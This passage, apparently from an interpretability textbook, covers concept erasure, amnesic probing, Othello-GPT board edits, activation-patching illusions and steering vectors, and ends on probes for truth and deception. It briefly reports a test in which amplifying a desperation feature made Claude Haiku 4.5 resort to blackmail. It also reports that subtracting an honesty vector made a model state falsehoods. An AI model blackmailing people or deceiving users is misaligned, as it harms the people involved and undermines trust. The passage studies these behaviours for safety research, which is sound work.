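Researchers can remove the grammatical number at "cabinet" and check whether the preference for "are" disappears, or change it from plural to singular and check whether the model switches to "is".

### Removing a property

A linear probe uses only the part of an activation *h* that lies along its weight vector *w*, and a projection removes that part:

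*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

Now *w* · *h*′ is zero for every fragment, so the probe always gives the same answer. The logistic probe from the previous section had *w* = (3, −3), and the activation for "The keys to the cabinet" was (2, 0). Here *w* · *h* is 6 and *w* · *w* is 18, so the projection subtracts a third of *w* and leaves (1, 1). The table applies this and two other methods to all four fragments:

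| Fragment | Original | Projection along *w* | Projection along *θ* | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The keys to the cabinet in the hall | (6, 4) | (5, 5) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
| The key to the cabinet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The key to the cabinet in the hall | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |

Projecting along *w* makes the old probe fail but leaves some information about number. The plural fragments now average (3, 3) and the singular ones (2, 2), and a new linear probe can use that difference.

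In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. In the example, a second round would turn all four activations into (0, 0), removing both number and the length of the fragment.

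*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on class averages removes linear information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the rest of the space less. In the example, the projection is along *θ*, the difference between the two averages. It removes number and preserves length in the second coordinate, but moves one of the activations by six units.

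*LEACE* (2023) works out the smallest edit that is enough. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a property with two values, the smallest edit that equalises the averages is

*h*′ = *h* − *θ* × [*θ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*θ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*θ*]

where *μ* is the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which is assumed to be invertible. The fraction measures how far an activation lies towards "plural", after correcting for correlations between coordinates, and the formula subtracts that multiple of *θ*. In the example, each activation moves by exactly one unit, "keys" and "key" end up in the same place, and both coordinates still reflect length.

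All of these methods target linear information. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP still reached 85.0%. The guarantee for linear classifiers also doesn't cover ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when the averages are equal, a linear score may still rank examples better than chance, as measured by AUC.

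### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They trained probes for six properties on its last-layer activations, removed each property with INLP, and had the model predict the word at each position. They also ran two controls. The first removed as many random directions as INLP had, because any large edit can do damage. The second gave the model back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

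In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to name, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
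| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries far better than guessing, which is about 59% accurate, but removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be decodable from a layer without the model needing it there. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end did the most damage at layer 6.

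The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When the word was hidden, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, that is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

The evidence that the model uses part of speech is stronger. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 tags lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% when random directions were removed. As one would expect, accuracy fell much more on conjunctions (from 78% to 4%) and determiners (from 82% to 17%) than on nouns (from 43% to 34%). In some sentences, the model predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". This puts part of speech on the "necessary" rung of the ladder of claims,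 provided that INLP removed little else.

*LEACE* repeats the experiment one layer at a time, with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while the exact method removed 17. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, and the exact method at layer 11. INLP's results about which layers matter were therefore probably due in part to the extra dimensions it removed.

A precise method can also remove a property from every layer, so that later layers can't use what an earlier one still provides. Removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random removal had no effect, and a cruder method raised the error to 3.24. For Pythia 12B, another open model, the precise method raised the error from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 one gets by using only token frequencies. A model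 that had lost only part of speech should do better than that, so even the precise method probably did additional damage.

### When removal hits the wrong property

Removal can also take out properties that correlate with the target. Suppose the training data for the running example contained only long plural fragments and short singular ones. The averages would be (6, 4) and (0, 0), and their difference would mix grammatical number with length. Removing it would remove both, and a researcher might attribute any damage to the loss of number alone.

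Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use features that only correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. They assume that the correlation holds among the examples nearest the decision boundary. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance between the boundary and those examples, gives weight to the correlated features because doing so widens the margin. Projecting along the probe's weights to remove the concept then damages the correlated features too.

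Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that didn't use the concept being removed. One judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. They trained this classifier on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it had no reason to rely on negation, and removing the concept should have changed nothing. Instead, INLP reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60% under the same condition. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers used the concept being removed. Removing random directions does little to prevent this mistake, because a random direction is unlikely to affect the features the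 classifier needs.

Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept that INLP was meant to remove. In an artificial dataset where the concept and the task label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy started to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal. The projections had mixed the concept into features that the classifier used.

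These experiments used INLP, but exact erasure doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes everything that covaries linearly with the labels. SPLINCE, a variant described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task. Researchers can also balance the data so that other properties are equally common in both classes, but only for properties they have thought of. A drop in performance after removing a property is therefore good evidence that the property is necessary for the task only if researchers have controlled for its likely correlates.

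### Editing an Othello board

Changing a property can be a more specific test than removing it, because the researcher can predict the new output. A clear example comes from a model that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

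In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each square was one token, and the model never saw a board or any rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

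They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% they got on an untrained network. MLP probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with over 25% on the untrained network. The state of the board could be decoded, but apparently it wasn't represented linearly.

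To test whether the model used it, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. Suppose E6 holds a white disc, and *B*′ is the same board with a black disc there. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation *x* by gradient descent until the probe reported *B*′:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

where *p*(*x*) is the probe's prediction, *L* its error relative to *B*′ and *α* the size of each step. They applied this at the last position, starting at a middle layer, and repeated it at each later layer. One edit would probably not have been enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier positions, which still reflected the old board.

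If *B*′ allows *N* legal moves, the model's *N* highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted every illegal move on this list and every legal move missing from it as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, where no sequence of legal moves could have produced the edited board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The edited model therefore almost always scored the legal moves highest, even for boards that could never have occurred in its training data.

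*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation was linear after all. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label squares as black, white or empty. In the paper's tests, linear probes with those labels reached at most 75% accuracy, but linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Whether "mine" means black or white depends on whose turn it is, so a probe for colour has to combine two facts in a way that a weighted sum can't.

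With the right labels, editing became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

Both studies convincingly reach the "causally effective" rung, because the edits produced the moves that the rules require. They don't show that the model always needs the board. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few empty squares remain. Editing the board still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the model may combine several procedures.

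They also explained part of the computation, but only how the model tells which squares are empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares the players have already used. The vectors these heads write point almost directly away from the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Over this step, a probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% to 98.9%.

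*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that these models also learned the layout of the board. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network. Ordinary language is harder to test this way, because there are rarely rules that specify exactly how the output should change when one fact changes.

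### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a model's activations without a probe. For the running example, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet", replacing that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether "are" has become more likely relative to "is".

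If it has, the component is causally effective. But its activation may contain much more than grammatical number. To test one direction *v* of length 1, the researcher can replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h*ₛ + (*v* · *h*ₚ − *v* · *h*ₛ) *v*

where *h*ₚ comes from the plural prompt and *h*ₛ from the singular one. If the model now prefers "are", it is tempting to conclude that *v* is where the model represents number.

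*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this conclusion can be wrong. For example, a tiny network can copy its input *x* using three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third does the copying.

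The activation is (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching the activation for 5 into the activation for 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch has used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, a route the network never uses by itself.

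This could easily happen in feed-forward blocks, because they have more neurons than outputs, so the matrix after the neurons ignores many directions. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should complete this one with "Mary". They used gradient descent to search for directions that would change the answer when patched. In one feed-forward layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

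Their main test for the illusion is to drop the part of *v* that the next matrix maps to zero and patch again with the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, the patch depended on variation that normally has no influence on the output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects correct directions. In the tiny network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), the unit that does the copying. Dropping the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would label the correct direction an illusion.

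But this counterexample depends on the length of the remaining vector. If we stretch that vector to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch produces the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. A network with a single output is too simple to show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that, in GPT-2, patching the disputed directions in feed-forward layers gave the intended answer in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases. GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original prompts, and in their own work on another model, similar patches succeeded about 85% of the time. They read the low figures as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patches moved the difference between the two names' logits, which can change a lot without reversing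 the answer.

Both sides accept that such directions exist and are probably common. Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how the network represents information, and reject the word "illusion". But these directions may not explain what a model does on ordinary inputs. The tiny network shows that a direction can control the output when someone patches it but not otherwise. The risk of being misled is greatest when a search selects directions for their effect on the output. The Othello directions are less vulnerable to this problem because Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the board and made the edits in the residual stream.

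### Locating a fact and editing it

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. Some researchers use a form of activation patching to locate a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and then edit the weights there. The edit changes a weight matrix *W* to *W* + *ab*ᵀ, which adds the vector *a* to the output, scaled by the dot product of the input with *b*. If patching shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

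As Makelov and colleagues report, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of edit can succeed even in layers that don't seem to contain the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit, like a patch, can work by opening a route that the model didn't use before. Patching an activation by *c* units along *v* changes the output of the next matrix by *c* × *Wv*. An edit produces the same change for a given prompt if *a* = *Wv* and the dot product of *b* with the original activation is *c*.

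Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misunderstood the role of the layers they located because they did not work out each step of the computation. The two explanations are compatible. In either case, a successful edit shows that the changed weights can control the answer (the "causally effective" rung), but it gives little evidence of where the fact was before the edit. Makelov and colleagues also cite work in which changing one fact often failed to update others that logically depend on it.

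Even when patching always produces the predicted output, it doesn't test the intermediate steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose stricter tests for a claimed mechanism in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They write the mechanism as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. Each step must match what its part computes, and replacing that part with the program's step must leave the final answer unchanged. Both conditions must also hold when several steps run in sequence, because small errors can accumulate.

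Palumbo and colleagues applied these tests to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. Its first block reads the clauses, and its second checks them against different combinations of true and false values for the variables. An explanation that passes reaches the top rung of the ladder for the inputs tested, but finding one requires a detailed account of the network's parts as well as a direction for the property.

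## Finding a concept direction and steering with it

Li and colleagues could use the rules of Othello to label their probe data correctly, but honesty has no such rules. A researcher who wants a direction for it has to prompt the model in ways that bring out the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Zou and colleagues built a programme called representation engineering around this idea, and it is the fullest attempt so far at top-down research on language models. The programme has two halves: reading, which finds a direction for a concept and uses it to score new text, and control, which changes the model's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

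### The reading method

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. For the concept of truthfulness, it works like this:

1. Write a template that makes the model judge the concept. Theirs asks it to "consider the amount of" truthfulness in a text, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is".
2. Insert texts that vary in truthfulness, typically between 5 and 128 of them, and record the activations at the last token.
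3. Pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and compute the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector *v*.
4. Score a new text by the dot product *v* · *h*, where *h* is its activation.

For something the model does, such as lying, the template contains two versions of an instruction, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty. The method compares activations at each token of the response. A reading vector for honesty found this way distinguished the two kinds of instruction in new examples with over 90% accuracy.

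The direction found depends heavily on how the prompts are paired. In the earlier four-fragment probe example, "The keys to the cabinet" had the activation (2, 0) and "The key to the cabinet" had (0, 0). The longer versions, ending in "in the hall", had (6, 4) and (4, 4). Pairing fragments of equal length gives the difference (2, 0) both times. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which would leave nothing because the two differences are identical, so Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference when they know which prompt is which. The differences (2, 0) and (−2, 0) then give the direction (1, 0), which is grammatical number. If the paired fragments instead had the same grammatical number but different lengths, the differences could be (4, 4) and (−4, −4), and the reading vector would measure length.

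The method finds *v* without labels, but a principal component has no preferred sign, so a few labelled examples are needed to determine which direction along *v* means "true". The same examples are used to choose the layer.

### Reading truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its hardest multiple-choice version, only one answer to each question is true. Zou and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, in three ways. In the standard method, they took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. In the prompted method, they had the model rate each answer with one of seven phrases and converted the phrases into numbers. They also used LAT, with three different sets of texts for finding the direction.

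| Model | Standard | Prompted | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0% to 58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6% to 54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9% to 69.8% |

These models are long out of date, so the scores are useful only for comparison with one another. Zou and colleagues conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers that contradict its own concept of truth. That is a lot to infer from the table, because the standard method measures how likely a piece of text is, and a popular misconception is likely text. For the 70B model, simply asking it to rate the answers closes about three quarters of the gap between standard scoring and the best LAT score. LAT adds evidence that the activations separate true answers from false ones better than either kind of output does, which puts truthfulness on the "decodable" rung,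 at least for these questions. The next section considers whether such directions track truth more generally.

Zou and colleagues also applied LAT to five ordinary question-answering benchmarks, where on average it beat prompting with the same number of examples. They warn that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average, because the few texts in a run can happen to share "superficial features" that the first principal component picks up. The direction that measured length failed in the same way. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation of scores across runs was about four points when the texts were random science questions, and less than two with the other two sets of texts.

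### Four ways to change the activations

The simplest control method adds the reading vector to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A negative *α* pushes *h* in the opposite direction. When Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vector, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States. Removal experiments instead use projection, which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

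Both operations use the same direction for every input, whereas a contrast vector is computed for each input separately. The model processes the same question with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and then with "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the two activations is the vector to add. Because a change in one layer alters all later ones, the user has to compute the vectors layer by layer, and answering takes more than three times as much computation.

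The fourth method, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), moves this cost into training. It attaches small trainable matrices to the attention weights and adjusts them to minimise

‖*h*(adapted) − (*h* + *αc* + *βv*)‖

at the tokens of the response, where *c* is the contrast vector. The adapted model learns to produce the shifted activations without the extra instructions. In text-based games, LoRRA lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and left its game reward almost unchanged.

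On TruthfulQA with standard scoring, the results were:

| Model | No control | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

Telling the model to be truthful did not raise the standard score, so the instruction alone does not explain the gain from contrast vectors. Contrast vectors worked best, but they provide the least evidence of a fixed direction for honesty because the method uses a new vector for every question. The reading vector, which is the candidate for such a direction, raised the score by only three to seven points.

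### What steering shows, and what it leaves open

Steering can show that a "decodable" direction is also "causally effective", but only if it changes the behaviour as predicted and by more than a comparable baseline does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. On questions where a model kept changing its wrong answer, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. A random direction that disturbed neutral text equally raised abstention by only 1 to 9 points, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. Steering also corrected 3% to 11% of the errors where the model had produced the right answer in another attempt, but random directions corrected 6% to 9%, so these corrections aren't good evidence that steering helped the model retrieve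 knowledge.

Even an effect well above the baseline doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can work through a dormant route, and the same can happen with steering. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned edit can open such a route even when the edit is no larger than the natural difference between two activations.

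Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how steering differs from prompting inside the model. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter and agree with the user. They ran each response through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations to find the instruction's effect at each token. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. In the layer where they applied it, steering left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers, the activations moved closer to the prompted ones. Steering and prompting can therefore bring out the same trait while changing the model's activations in quite different ways.

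Different directions can also have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge. The selected role vectors achieved 68% and 98% of the reduction from a vector made specifically against sycophancy on two models, despite having low cosine similarity to it. They may still act on the same mechanism later in the model, but a successful steering experiment doesn't identify a unique sycophancy direction.

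### Good detectors can be bad levers

Zou and colleagues noticed early on that a direction can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. They compared several ways to find a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression gave the direction that detected utility most accurately, but adding it barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means gave a direction that worked well for detection, steering and removal.

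*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measures detection by AUC. For steering, another language model gives the output three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an output that mentions the bridge in every sentence still scores poorly if it ignores the instruction or is incoherent.

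| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe ranks near the top at detecting concepts but near the bottom at steering. LAT's poor result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Wu and colleagues paired examples at random and used no template. Zou and colleagues had already found that dropping the template greatly reduces accuracy.

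The four fragments show why a good probe can steer badly. A plural subject adds (2, 0) to the activation, but the logistic probe points along (1, −1), where the −1 helps it ignore length. If we steer "The key to the cabinet", at (0, 0), by adding 2 × (1, −1), we get (2, −2). The first coordinate now matches a plural subject, but the length correction has made an unwanted change to the second, which is lower than for any of the fragments.

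Sadeghi and Becker tested this explanation with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

*w*(*λ*) ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ *θ*

Here *θ* is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within each class and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a probe that corrects for other sources of variation, and a very large one gives the difference of means. They measured detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, using steering strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The best probes detected the concepts with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for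 sentiment its effect was about as strong.

Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a feature for "hair" in a late layer produced fluent sentences about hair. To find output features, Arad and colleagues amplify each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether its associated words become more likely.

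With features selected this way, the AxBench steering score rose from the published 0.191 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.140 to 0.470 in another. Part of the gain came from their own set-up, which scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the selection. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) likewise report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a fine-tuning baseline, when researchers use labelled data to choose and name the features.

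Some features look alike even by these descriptions but have different effects. In a preliminary Anthropic note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The first feeds later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the second feeds features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Whether a feature steers the model therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the feature.

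Goel and colleagues then had a language model guess which of three to five similar features would steer on a given prompt, for ten groups. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the later features added. The gain is modest and based on few examples, but the distinction can matter for safety. Of several features related to desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when amplified. Its connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others' connections led to features about discussing it.

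### How reliable steering is

An average effect can hide many failures. If a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is a gain of 0.8. Tan, Chanin and colleagues therefore measured the effect on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 multiple-choice datasets about traits and opinions, with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they added the difference-of-means vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit difference between the two answers. A positive slope means steering works as intended for that question.

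Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the trait. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the training data. Many vectors also favoured "Yes" over "No". A researcher who tested only one answer format might attribute an effect to the concept when it partly comes from the format.

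When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

Before relying on a steering vector, users can check for signs that it may be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the individual activation differences point in similar directions and the activations for the two behaviours form clearly separate groups. If the differences point in different directions, their average may not represent any of them well.

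### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to automate the search for directions that correspond to character traits. The user supplies only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. According to Heyman and Vandeputte, the pipeline then generates questions, along with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. Users can monitor the trait with this vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector as the model writes.

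A stranger use is preventative steering, which *adds* the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning on data that would teach the model that trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Supporters of the method had checked that it preserves general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested what else it changes, using vectors for hallucination and sycophancy on three models.

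The hallucination vector had its largest effect on how often harmful requests succeeded. At full strength, it cut their success rate on one benchmark from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 72% to 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The models still hallucinated at a rate of 70% or more, and their general knowledge scores hardly changed. The fine-tuning data may partly explain the drop in successful harmful requests, because it seemed to weaken refusals by itself and the vector partly undid that damage. The sycophancy vector caused smaller changes, which for each model went in opposite directions on at least two safety benchmarks. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results do show that a vector named after the contrast used to find it may also change other behaviour.

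### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

On AxBench in 2025, a well-chosen prompt beat every steering method, and most forms of fine-tuning did too. Heyman and Vandeputte have since narrowed the gap by making steering imitate a prompt. Their method adds

*α* · ReLU(*w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

to each activation, where *z* is the steering direction. The middle factor works like a small probe that decides how strongly to steer at each token. They train *w*, *b* and *z* so that the steered activations match those of a successful prompt, either in one layer or in all of them.

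| AxBench steering score | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Best fine-tuning baseline (LoReFT) | 0.805 | 0.777 |
| Imitation of prompts, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

For persona traits, the all-layer version also expressed the trait slightly more than prompting did on two Llama models and clearly more on Qwen 2.5 7B (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100), with equally coherent text. Plain difference-of-means steering scored only 29 to 35 under the same condition. But calling the best version "steering" broadens the term, because it learns a direction and a rule for applying it in every layer, which is closer to fine-tuning than to adding one vector.

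It also comes closer to describing what a prompt does. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the activations it produced from about the tenth layer onwards were more similar to the original prompt's than those from a paraphrase of that prompt. The match shows where and how strongly the prompt changes the activations, but not which heads and neurons make the change.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 85.7% and the best steering method 71.9%, although steering did as well as prompting or better on two of the other three models. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that one direction per layer is not enough. Some instructions also contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "write in sections" cannot specify. Combining a prompt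 with steering worked better than the prompt alone on all four models, but sometimes made the text less coherent.

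## Probes for truth and deception

Zou and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that separate true answers from false ones on one set of questions. A probe that reliably separated them could show that an answer contradicts information the model has computed, even when the text gives no sign of it. But researchers can only train and test such a probe on examples they can label, and in many datasets several properties produce the same labels.

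### False statements, lies and deception

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. We can say the model treats an answer as true if it gives that answer consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another.

| Answer | True? | Treated as true? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: "Canberra" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistake: "Sydney", from a model that learned the wrong capital | No | Yes | No |
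| Fiction: "Sydney", from a character in a story the user asked for | No | No | No |
| Lie: "Sydney", to make the user lose a quiz | No | No | Yes |
| Failed lie: "Canberra", from a model that learned "Sydney", to make the user lose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading truth: "Sydney is the largest city", to make the user lose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a dataset contains only correct answers and lies, each column predicts the other two perfectly. A probe trained on it might detect any of the three properties, and its accuracy wouldn't show which.

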